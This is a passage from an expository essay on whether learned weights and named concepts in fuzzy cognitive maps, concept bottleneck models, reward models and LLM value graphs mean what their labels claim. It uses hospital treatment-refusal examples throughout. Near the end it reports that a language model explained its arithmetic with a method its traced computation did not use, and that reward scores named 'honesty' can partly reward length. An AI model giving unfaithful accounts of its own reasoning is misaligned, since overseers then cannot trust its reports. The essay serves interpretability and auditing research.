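Intervals narrow the weights further. Suppose ethicists allow a weight between 0.3 and 0.5 for benefit and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the wish. If the weights must sum to 1, the weight on benefit can still range from 0.3 to 0.5, so the output for the refused treatment lies between 0.27 and 0.50. The refusal now stands except where the output reaches 0.50. The ethicists' upper limit on benefit protects the patient here, and the data contributed little. That may be a good way to build an adviser, as long as its makers present the weights as the ethicists' judgment. The ethicists must also agree on these limits, which is harder than agreeing on signs.

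Tsimenidis (2021), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, warns that training a map with a particle swarm requires constraints, since otherwise the swarm may change the map "to the point of losing its meaning". The same survey recommends FCMs because "we can know exactly how they reach a certain conclusion". Both statements can be true, because we can follow every step of a calculation even when its parts no longer stand for anything.

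There is little good evidence on how much such restrictions reduce accuracy. *Attractor FCM* (Kafantaris, 2026) trained maps of 20 to 51 concepts while keeping only the links that an expert had drawn. Removing this restriction left the error the same to three decimal places in all seven test scenarios. This could mean that the expert's structure doesn't reduce accuracy, but such exact agreement could also mean that the restriction was never active in the comparison. Kafantaris suggests that the training method kept to the expert's links even without the restriction. In another comparison in the same paper, unrestricted training was much more accurate in two of the scenarios.

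### Preferring few or small weights

Preferring fewer links helped a lot in Stach's experiments, as the table above shows. When Stach told the algorithm the true density of a five-concept map, it recovered the weights almost exactly. But for a 40-concept map with 20% of the possible links, it found only 36% of the links that were really there.

The slurry map shows how little the data contributed to this choice. Stach trained it with assumed densities from 10% to 100%. The activation error on new runs stayed between 0.132 and 0.151, while the weight error went from 0.117 at an assumed density of 40% to 0.392 at 100%. Stach concluded that many structurally different maps behave alike. Even the lowest weight error, 0.117, is worse than the 0.076 an empty map would have had, which is the average size of the slurry map's weights when missing links count as zero.

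In the two-link graph, preferring fewer links does not settle whether to use only benefit or only the wish, because each needs one link. LASSO, which penalizes the sum of the weights' sizes, does not settle it either, because the weights add up to 1 in both cases, as they do when each is 0.5. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights, so it favors 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. With these weights, the output for a refused treatment is exactly 0.5, which counts as approval under METHAD's threshold, so a patient would be treated against their will because ridge regression favors equal weights.

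### Cases that separate the considerations

The most direct remedy is to add cases in which the considerations conflict. If ethicists label the useful but refused treatment with 0.08, only the weights 0 and 1 fit, so this one case determines the weights, which thousands of cases without a conflict could not do. One case is enough here because these weights also fit all the others. When a graph cannot fit every case, the search trades errors off against each other, and the other cases may outweigh a few conflicts. METHAD's developers reduced its error on refusals by adding variations with such conflicts.

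Writing separating cases takes work, because twenty answers about a patient form 190 pairs, and somebody has to invent and label a plausible case for each pair that matters. The labels are also hardest to get where they are most needed, because ethicists who agree on easy cases may disagree when two values conflict. If they do, the data still don't determine the weights, but the reason is now visible. Separating cases also cannot determine the sign of a hidden concept. For that, the ethicists would have to rate the concept itself, for example by saying how strongly respect for autonomy counts against treatment in each case.

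### Reporting how much the weights vary

Modellers can also train the graph many times and publish the range of each weight. If no weight in the two-link graph may exceed 1, training from random starting points would give weights on benefit scattered between 0 and 1, though the two weights would still sum to 1. Readers could see from the range that the data had not determined the individual weights.

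The range can look narrower than it is, though. Some of the regression methods in *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* compute the weights with a matrix operation called a pseudoinverse. When many solutions fit equally well, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, so in this example it would give 0.5 for both weights on every run. An auditor would do better to search for the smallest and largest values of each weight that keep the error within an agreed margin, and then do the same for the output in cases of conflict. In the two-link graph, with both weights between 0 and 1, the output for a refused treatment ranges from 0.08 to 0.92.

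Averaging weights across runs can also mislead. If half of the runs give a hidden concept a link of +0.8 and the other half give the reversed version, with -0.8, the average is zero, although the concept matters in every run. Even without reversed signs, a map with averaged weights may not behave like the average of the maps. When Stach ran Banini and Bearman's averaged slurry map beside the three experts' own maps, one concept settled near 1 in the averaged map and in one expert's map, but at about 0.95 and 0.8 in the other two. Publishing the individual sets of weights avoids this problem.

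### Choosing a good model from many

Some researchers see an opportunity when many models fit equally well, because one of them may be simple enough to understand, and a hospital can use that one without losing accuracy. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that, under certain conditions, a large Rashomon set is likely to contain models from a simpler class. They suggest that a modeller can suspect a large Rashomon set when very different algorithms all do about equally well on the same data.

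People can also choose between weights by criteria other than simplicity. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly and colleagues present a program for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. It finds many accurate versions of a classifier at once, so a user who objects to a stored example can quickly switch to a version without it. They used the program to correct a skin cancer classifier. A hospital could similarly choose the weights 0 and 1 for the two-link graph, since they respect every refusal and fit the training cases as well as any others.

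This answer is good for a graph that makes the decisions, because its weights are whatever the hospital installs, and an auditor can examine how it behaves without asking whether other graphs would have fitted the cases. It doesn't help anyone who wants to learn from the weights how ethicists think or how a slurry flows. The simplest of Stach's slurry maps, trained with an assumed density of 10%, had a slightly lower activation error than the densest one (0.141 against 0.151). It would also have been much easier to read, but it contained only one in ten of the real links.

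## Do the named concepts mean what their labels say?

Renaming METHAD's "autonomy" node "node 14" would not change any output, because the calculation doesn't use the label, which a designer chose. To show that the label is accurate, someone has to compare the node's values with judgments of autonomy. METHAD's training cases contained no such judgments, so the node's value is whatever number helped to produce the recommendation.

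Most of the evidence on whether named concepts match their labels comes from image classifiers. The match is easier to check with pictures, since anyone can look at a photograph of a bird and see whether its wings are black.

### Deciding from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea, a classifier in two parts. The first part turns an input such as a knee x-ray into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs". The second part computes the decision from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum, which makes it a small weighted graph. The training data include the correct value of every named concept. When designers train both parts together, they minimize

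decision error + k × concept error

where k sets how much the concepts count. With k at zero, the model is an ordinary neural network and the names have no effect.

Designers can also train the parts separately, with the second part learning from the true concept values. Koh and colleagues tried both joint and separate training on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color. The jointly trained model graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network (an average error of 0.42 against 0.44 on a four-level scale), but it misidentified 20% of the birds, compared with the ordinary network's 17.5%.

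The main attraction was that a person could correct the model. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image can change that score, and the second part then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues point out that such a correction makes sense only if the model's concepts match the real ones, and they suggest measuring the match by how accurately the model predicts each concept. Later experiments showed that this accuracy can be perfect even when the match is poor.

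### What a score of 0.7 can carry

Suppose a model reads patients' notes, gives each patient a score for decisional capacity, and respects a refusal of treatment if the score is above 0.8. It learned from the records of a hospital where doctors respected refusals only from capable patients under 80. Age is not among the model's named concepts.

| Patient | Capacity score | Rounded to yes or no | Decision |
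|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, under 80 | 0.9 | Yes | Respect the refusal |
| Capable, over 80 | 0.7 | Yes | Override it |
| Not capable, under 80 | 0.1 | No | Override it |
| Not capable, over 80 | 0.1 | No | Override it |

The rounded scores are right for every patient, so a test of concept accuracy gives 100%. The only link, from capacity to respecting the refusal, has the right sign. But the older patient scores 0.7 instead of 0.9 because of her age, and as a result she receives a treatment she refused. A reader would probably take the 0.7 to mean that her capacity is slightly doubtful.

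This is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its label does not name, and the decision uses that information. Intervening on the value exposes the leakage. If a doctor examines the older patient, agrees that she is capable and enters a 1, the decision changes, even though the doctor has only confirmed what the rounded score already showed.

### Early demonstrations

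In 2021 two groups found leakage in real models. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues built a model that had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A model that used only the concepts should have been right half the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

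The researchers trained the concept part first and on its own, so it had not learned about odd and even numbers. But its scores were probabilities. A seven and a three are both "not a four", but the one that looks more like a four gets a higher score, and the second part learned to use these differences.

In their next experiment, the model had to say whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but it had named concepts for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so the named concepts alone can't settle it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, performance should have been at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Information about the third quantity had entered the scores for the other two, and the learned weights then misrepresented how much one of the named concepts mattered.

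In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee x-rays to train models with one concept each. Grading from the true value of a single concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A node that supports such good grades must contain much more than the one feature in its name. Models whose parts were trained separately had errors about as high as those from the true concept, as they should if the node contains only that feature.

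The same researchers mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird photographs. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. The researchers caution that the mapping methods may be poorly suited to concepts, so the x-ray experiment is the stronger evidence.

A graph like METHAD allows less leakage than an image model. A doctor enters the facts, and a middle node receives only what its links carry, so an auditor can follow the links backwards and list everything that could have affected "autonomy". An auditor can't make such a list for a node in an image model that draws on every pixel of an x-ray.

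### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the extra information that a concept's score gives about the decision, compared with the concept's true value:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) - I(c, y)/H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision y, and I is how much knowing the model's score ĉ or the true value c reduces it. In the hospital example, if the four kinds of patient are equally common, knowing whether a patient is really capable removes 38% of the uncertainty about what the doctors did. Knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

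Parisini and colleagues also compared pairs of models that perform equally well on ordinary tests. Two of their models classified pictures of simple 3D shapes with 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the task. They differed only in how much the concepts had counted in training. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model stayed at 100% and the other fell to about 33%, because its second part had relied on other information in the scores. Across eight datasets, the leakage measure correlated with this loss of accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84.

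Leakage was higher when concepts counted for little in training, when the scores could express more than the true values, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the second part was too simple for the task. This matters because designers often choose a plain weighted sum for the second part so that people can read it. If the right decision depends on something a sum cannot express, training can distort the concept scores until a sum works, which leaves the weights easy to read but changes the concepts they apply to.

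Some newer models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, so they can store even more information that the concept's label doesn't describe. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which such models identified birds about equally well after researchers removed up to 90% of the named concepts.

A low leakage score is not enough for a model to pass an audit, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a standard concept bottleneck model a score of 0.052 and another design, ECBM, a score of only 0.002. ECBM scores lower because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor therefore has to check both what the concepts contain and whether the decision uses them.

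### Right decisions from wrong concepts

A concept can also mean something entirely different from its label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which a neural network recognizes concepts and a fixed rule draws the conclusion. Its main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, the network can report a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, and every decision will still be correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

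Mislabeled concepts become dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose the engineers add a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The car would then drive at a pedestrian, because the network has labeled that person a red light.

A hospital rule can have the same weakness. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment if the patient refuses it or if it would be futile. A model can swap the concepts of refusal and futility and still get every decision right. If the hospital later lets a second doctor overrule a finding of futility, that doctor may unknowingly overrule a refusal that the model has labelled as futility. The hidden concepts of a fuzzy cognitive map have a similar problem, since training can reverse their signs without affecting the output, but in the hospital example two concepts exchange meanings.

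A model that learns the rule as well as the concepts can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe a model that sees two digits and must say whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model can get them all right by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. In a weighted graph these would be links of +1 and -1, and a reader might look for a reason why the second digit counts against the sum being odd, though none exists. The model fails on even-odd pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues prove conditions under which training must find the intended concepts and rule, but in their experiments the usual countermeasures often failed to meet those conditions.

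Designers can look for some of these problems before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and checks whether only one assignment of meanings satisfies all the rules. More than one assignment satisfies "pedestrian or red light", because swapping the two concepts doesn't change the rule. A few labeled examples can help a lot. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labeled image per digit to identify the correct assignment in a handwritten-digit task. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that a handful of labeled examples made the learned concepts much more accurate, including on a driving dataset.

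### Concepts labeled by other models

Concept labels are expensive because an expert has to judge every concept in every example. Some designers now get them from foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on huge amounts of text and images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on these labels with models trained on human labels.

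One task was to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes of their faces, such as glasses or hair color. The models with machine-made labels scored 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 on this task. But their concept scores averaged between 0.32 and 0.51, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 for the model that had learned from human labels. In an explanation such as "female, because of the earrings," the earrings would often not have been there.

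The quality of the labels mattered. On bird photographs, the best labeling model agreed closely with the human labels, and the classifier trained on its labels reached 0.79 for its concepts. The labeling models in this comparison were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. But the celebrity result shows that accurate decisions are not evidence of accurate concepts, however good the labeling becomes.

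### Scores for helpfulness and honesty

Named values also appear in the training of language models. Developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Most reward models give a single number. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), first scores an answer on named criteria and then combines the scores with weights. According to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), there are 19 criteria, including honesty, verbosity and safety. The weights depend on the user's request, so there is no single set to inspect.

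The criteria are less separate than their names. ArmoRM's developers took a language model that already predicted which of two answers people would prefer, froze it, and fitted a linear layer on top to produce the named scores. Every criterion is therefore a different weighted sum of the same internal features. A made-up example with two features shows what can follow:

helpfulness = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × length

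honesty = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × length

If the two criteria, helpfulness and honesty, count equally, the total is 0.65 × accuracy + 0.35 × length. About a third of the weight is on length, which is in neither criterion's name, and a longer answer gets a higher score for honesty. Someone reading the weights would still conclude that the model treats helpfulness and honesty as equally important.

Real scores tend to move together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) bases its theory on the assumption that better answers usually improve on several attributes at once. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) scores the actions of software agents on five named dimensions and treats them as independent because no two have a correlation above 0.47, although two scores with that correlation share 22% of their variance. Even a correlation of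 zero would not prove that the dimensions are separate. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model whose concepts were uncorrelated, and they could still predict each concept from the nodes for the others.

Part of the problem is in the human ratings these models learn from. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's ratings of answers with measurable features of the text. People rated longer answers as more factual (an association of 0.09), while the density of information hardly mattered (0.01). Both associations are small, but if a model reproduced such ratings perfectly, its "factuality" score would still partly reflect length. Ratings are also less reliable for some criteria than for others. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that in the HelpSteer2 dataset, the reliability of a single rater was 0.62 for helpfulness and only 0.26 for coherence, so a "coherence" score reflects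 much less agreement among raters.

Replacing the raters with language models doesn't necessarily make this worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for the halo effect, in which a rater who likes an essay scores it higher on every trait. On one set of essays, the halo effect was between 0.07 and 0.36 for the language models, and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the method. With a different calibration, the human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26.

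*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring with named criteria, notes that a weighted sum of scores assumes each criterion contributes independently, but in practice some criteria count only if others are met. For example, clear wording adds little value to a false answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

Changing a score by hand in a weighted sum is a poor test of what the score means. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.5, raising it by 1 always raises the total by 0.5, whatever the score measures. Auditors learn more by changing the answer being scored. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, say that a language model judging text must change its verdict after a small edit that alters the quality in question, and must keep the same verdict after an edit that does not.

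To test an honesty score, an auditor could replace one true sentence in an answer with a false one of the same length and tone, which should lower the score. Rewording the answer without changing its claims should not change the score. The false sentence may also lower the helpfulness score, and it should, because false information doesn't help people. The auditor therefore has to write down beforehand which scores each edit should affect.

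Agreement with human judgments is a weaker test, because a score could match people fairly often without measuring the quality it is named after. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

When the true concept values are known, replacing a model's scores with them is a good test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy proves leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. The absence of a drop is especially inconclusive for designs that insert true values at random during training. In two of five datasets, the researchers found that the parts of such models that correct values activate carried extra information about the answer. These models do well when people correct their concept values, partly because the corrections also bring in that extra information.

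### Remedies and what they cost

Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in training reduces leakage but never to zero, and that with too much weight the model often fails to learn its task. Training on concepts also requires labels. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed for a reward model by choosing those expected to be most informative, and reports no loss of accuracy in predicting people's preferences.

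Rounding each concept to yes or no is more drastic. The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 then disappears before the decision. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured almost no leakage in models of this kind. The cost in accuracy varied enormously between their three image datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concepts as graded scores | Concepts as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
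| Birds | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

Rounding does not reduce accuracy for the birds, whose 112 concepts describe the species well. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given their true values is correct about 12% of the time. The models with graded scores reach at least 71%, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the concept names do not cover. Yet both kinds of model predict the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy.

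MCBM, one of the models with graded scores, has a training penalty on information beyond the concept itself. It still reached 72% on PartImageNet, so some of that information must have remained.

Yes-or-no concepts can also fail to reflect what is in the input. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial images with one attribute swapped for another. The yes-or-no models detected the new attribute in only 31% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance, and the graded ones did no better. The models had apparently memorized which attributes go with which species, so they reported the attributes the species usually has. A hospital model could fail similarly by inferring a patient's wishes from the diagnosis, and nobody would notice until a patient wanted something unusual.

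### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have been too strict about leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to them will often be too inaccurate to be useful. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and still lets people correct each named concept.

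To show that this is possible, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed nodes. Training also penalized errors made when the model received the true concept values. The classifier was right 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. It predicted the named concepts about as well as that model and improved more when people corrected them. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two models without leakage share when they start from different random numbers.

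This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes correction impossible, but it is less convincing about explanation. A reader cannot tell from five large weights on named concepts how much 500 smaller weights contribute together, and in this classifier the unnamed nodes probably account for most of the 26 points of extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that explanations from a model without leakage are also partial when concepts are missing.

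Most people would accept an unnamed part in a model that identifies birds if it made the model more accurate. But in a decision about treating someone against their will, the unnamed part may be what the patient has a right to object to. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model as a sign that the list of concepts needs work, and asking experts what is missing.

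In the hospital example, no rule based on yes-or-no capacity can match more than three quarters of the records, because the doctors treated capable patients differently according to age. The mismatch gives the hospital a reason to examine how its doctors had been deciding. A model that gave older patients a capacity score of 0.7 would have matched every record, leaving the hospital without that reason.

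## Does a graph drawn of a language model show how the model decides?

A hospital can study how its doctors have been deciding by fitting a weighted graph to their past decisions. The graph is a surrogate model of the doctors, who go on deciding as before. Most graphs of language models are surrogates too. The links in a faithful graph would correspond to steps in the model's own calculation, but it is much easier to draw a graph that only matches the model's answers, as a psychologist explained long before language models existed.

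### Matching a judge's verdicts

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described clinicians' judgments with weighted sums. A clinician reads a set of scores about a patient and gives a verdict, J. The modeller then looks for the weights that bring

A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + ... + A_kX_k

as close as possible to J, where the X's are the scores and the A's their weights. Hoffman was open about how little this reveals of the clinician's thinking. By "mental process" he meant only a formula that connects information with verdicts, "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

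Suppose a doctor accepts a refusal only if the patient is both capable and well informed. She checks capacity first, and if it is missing she looks no further. A model that adds the two facts, each weighted 0.5, and accepts the refusal if the total is at least 0.8 will reach the same decision as the doctor for every patient, as long as the records score each fact as 0 or 1. But in the model, one fact can partly make up for the other, which the doctor doesn't allow. If a new form permits scores in between, a well-informed patient with a capacity of 0.7 gets a total of 0.85, and the model accepts a refusal that the doctor would override.

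A score can get a weight even if the judge never saw it. In the earlier example of patients in pain, reported pain minus expressiveness equals real pain. A nurse might judge pain correctly by watching how patients move, without seeing either score. The weights +1 and -1 would still reproduce the nurse's verdicts perfectly. In a similar example from Hoffman, one score correlates 0.4 with the verdicts, a second does not correlate with them, and the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The best weights for standardized scores are then 0.8 and -0.566, and Hoffman pointed out that the second weight would be the same even if the judge had no access to that score.

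Hoffman's remedy was a "relative weight", which multiplies each score's weight by that score's correlation with the verdicts and divides by the share of the variance that the model explains. In his example the relative weights are 1 and 0, so the second score drops out. They are also 1 and 0 for the nurse, which correctly removes expressiveness but attributes all her verdicts to a pain report she never read.

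Hoffman avoids this problem in his experiments by giving every judge the same recorded information and nothing else. An auditor can do something similar with a language model, because she controls the whole prompt. But the prompt's wording, a patient's name or the order of the facts may affect the answer without appearing among the scores.

Researchers later replaced human judges with linear models of those judges, a practice known as bootstrapping. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that the model's advantage is consistency, since no human uses information exactly the same way every time. A model can outperform a judge without matching the judge's reasoning. However, once a hospital uses the model's weighted sum in place of the doctor, the sum determines the decisions, and its weights no longer have to match anybody's thinking.

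### Maps that language models extract from text

Axelrod's coders turned documents into maps by hand, and language models can now do much of this work. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, divide it into three steps. The language model first lists the nouns in a text, then keeps those that stand for something that can increase or decrease, and finally searches for a verb connecting each pair. The verb determines the sign and weight of the link, and the language model quotes the passage as evidence. A link in such a map therefore means that a text describes one thing as affecting another.

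The main example is a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and two coauthors. Given the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 concepts in it and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map had 24 concepts, so the two models agreed on only 11. Panda and his coauthors also compared Gemini's map of a single paragraph with one that a person had drawn. On the four concepts the maps shared, both repeated the same two-step cycle. This result is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one paragraph and one person's map.

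An earlier experiment had a better standard of comparison. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025) started with a finished map and had Gemini describe it, then rebuild it from the description. The original was a map of clinical depression with 14 concepts and 180 positive links. From a detailed but clumsy text of 824 words, Gemini recovered 178 links, with an average error of about 0.08 per possible link. After Gemini rewrote the text in more natural English, it recovered only 89 links, and 27 of them were negative because three concepts had turned into their opposites, such as "appetite" for "loss of appetite".

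According to the same paper, the procedure removes weak links and preserves strong ones. Its smaller example, with six closely connected symptoms, doesn't quite fit that description. The rebuilt map lost a link with a weight of 0.8 from depression to feelings of worthlessness but kept one of 0.5 from slowed movement to the same feelings. Someone who sees only the rebuilt map would conclude that depression has no direct effect on worthlessness.

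How the researchers divide a text also affects the map. In *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read an essay by the political scientist Graham Allison on whether the United States and China are heading for war. It produced a map of 9 concepts and 10 links when it read the essay whole, and one of 28 concepts and 42 links when it read the essay in 16 pieces. With four pieces or fewer, all the eigenvalues of the table of weights were zero, as they are in any map without loops. Feedback, the main reason for using an FCM, apparently entered the map only when the essay was split into more than four pieces.

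The researchers then held "rising power's ambition" at its maximum in eight maps, and the war concept stayed on in seven of them. Gemini extracted only three of the eight maps from the essay, and the researchers calculated the other five from those three, so there is less agreement than seven out of eight suggests. Among the three extracted maps, the war concept stayed on in two but not in the one from the last part of the essay.

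The way calculated maps are combined can also heavily affect their results. In *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) made seven random variants of a published map of stroke risk to stand in for seven experts. They mixed the variants once with preset weights and once with weights that favour experts whose answers differ from the consensus. When they switched on "age", stroke risk ended up off in the first mixture but kept recurring in the second.

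All of these comparisons test a map against a text or another map. A perfect map of Allison's essay would show what Allison wrote, but not how Gemini decides anything. The same is true of a map of a language model's explanation of its own decision, because the map can be no more faithful to the decision than the explanation is. For example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal calculation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. A map extracted from this explanation would contain a concept for carrying, which did not appear in the calculation they traced.

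One map built from text, in *LLM for the development of FCM* (Kafantaris, 2026), does describe a language model's judgments, though the paper presents it as a map of hotel guests' preferences. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, read 1,505 Greek hotel reviews and scored each on nine aspects, such as staff and noise, and on overall satisfaction. Gradient descent then found the weights that best predict the satisfaction score from the other nine. On reviews held back from training, the map explained about 80% of the variation in the satisfaction score.

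Since Qwen produced all ten scores, the map is a model of a judge in Hoffman's sense. The weight of 0.65 on staff, the largest of the nine, describes how Qwen's satisfaction scores vary with its staff scores. Qwen may have formed an overall impression of each review first and let it affect every score. Kafantaris concedes that the map would have passed the tests even with invalid labels, so somebody had to check the labels by hand. The predicted satisfaction correlates with hotels' official ratings, at 0.33 for all hotels and 0.81 for those with at least ten reviews. That supports the satisfaction scores but doesn't test the individual weights.

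### Graphs of a model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, built their graph from a language model's behaviour rather than from a text. They gave two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, a questionnaire about 17 values, such as achievement, empathy and resilience. Each value had more than 20 yes-or-no questions, and its score was the average of the answers.

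Kang and colleagues needed the scores to vary so they could see which ones moved together. They had each model answer in 100 roles, each with a name, job and personality type, and once with no role. They also changed the models' internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They picked 25 features and amplified each a hundredfold across the 101 role conditions, which gave them 2,525 sets of scores.

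A standard procedure, the Peter-Clark algorithm, turned the scores into a graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values and deletes a link if the two values are statistically independent once some of the others are held constant. It then gives a direction to each remaining link for which the pattern of dependence allows only one. The links have no numerical weights. A link from empathy to resilience would mean that a change in the model's empathy score causes a change in its resilience score.

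Kang and colleagues tested this on 25 new roles and new questions. When a value changed, they checked how often the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often the other values did. For comparison, they used a graph that OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn from a well-known psychological theory of human values.

| What the researchers changed | Downstream in the learned graph | Not downstream | Downstream in GPT-4o's graph | Not downstream |
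|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, internal feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graph contains information about these models, especially about Llama when the researchers changed its features. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, since the values it placed downstream changed less often than the rest. Gemma and Llama also drew graphs of their own values, but these did no better than GPT-4o's, so asking a model how its values are connected evidently can't replace measuring the connections.

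But about half of the values that the learned graph marks as unaffected changed too, so an auditor could not use it to rule out side effects. The test also counts any change in a score, whether up or down. If a hospital made a model more concerned with achievement, the graph might correctly show that the model's empathy toward patients would change, but not whether it would increase or decrease.

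It is also doubtful that the links are causal. The Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that nothing outside the graph influences two of its values at once, but giving Gemma a new role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average. If playing a nurse raises both empathy and resilience, the two scores rise together even if neither affects the other. Amplifying a single feature is a cleaner test because it changed only about four values on average. Finally, the scores come from general questions, such as whether one should always be nice to others, and a model's answers to these may be a poor guide to what it recommends for a patient who refuses treatment.

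### Links that record which value is wiser

The "moral graph" describes what people think a model should value, though it resembles a graph of a model's own values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had 500 Americans each discuss one of three difficult requests with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. In one request, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in answering, and wrote a card for each value. Each card lists things to pay attention to, so it is much more specific than a word such as "autonomy".

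GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph got a link from the first value to the second that applied in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. Each participant judged three stories, so links are based on an average of at most 15 votes each.

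The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. It models a person who keeps following links to wiser values and now and then jumps to a random one. The values where this person spends the most time win. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a value that many other links lead to, so here too the effect of a link depends on the rest of the graph.

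Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are a weak point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each transition look like a gain in wisdom, so some people may have voted for a transition because its story was persuasive. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the reverse transition could test this.

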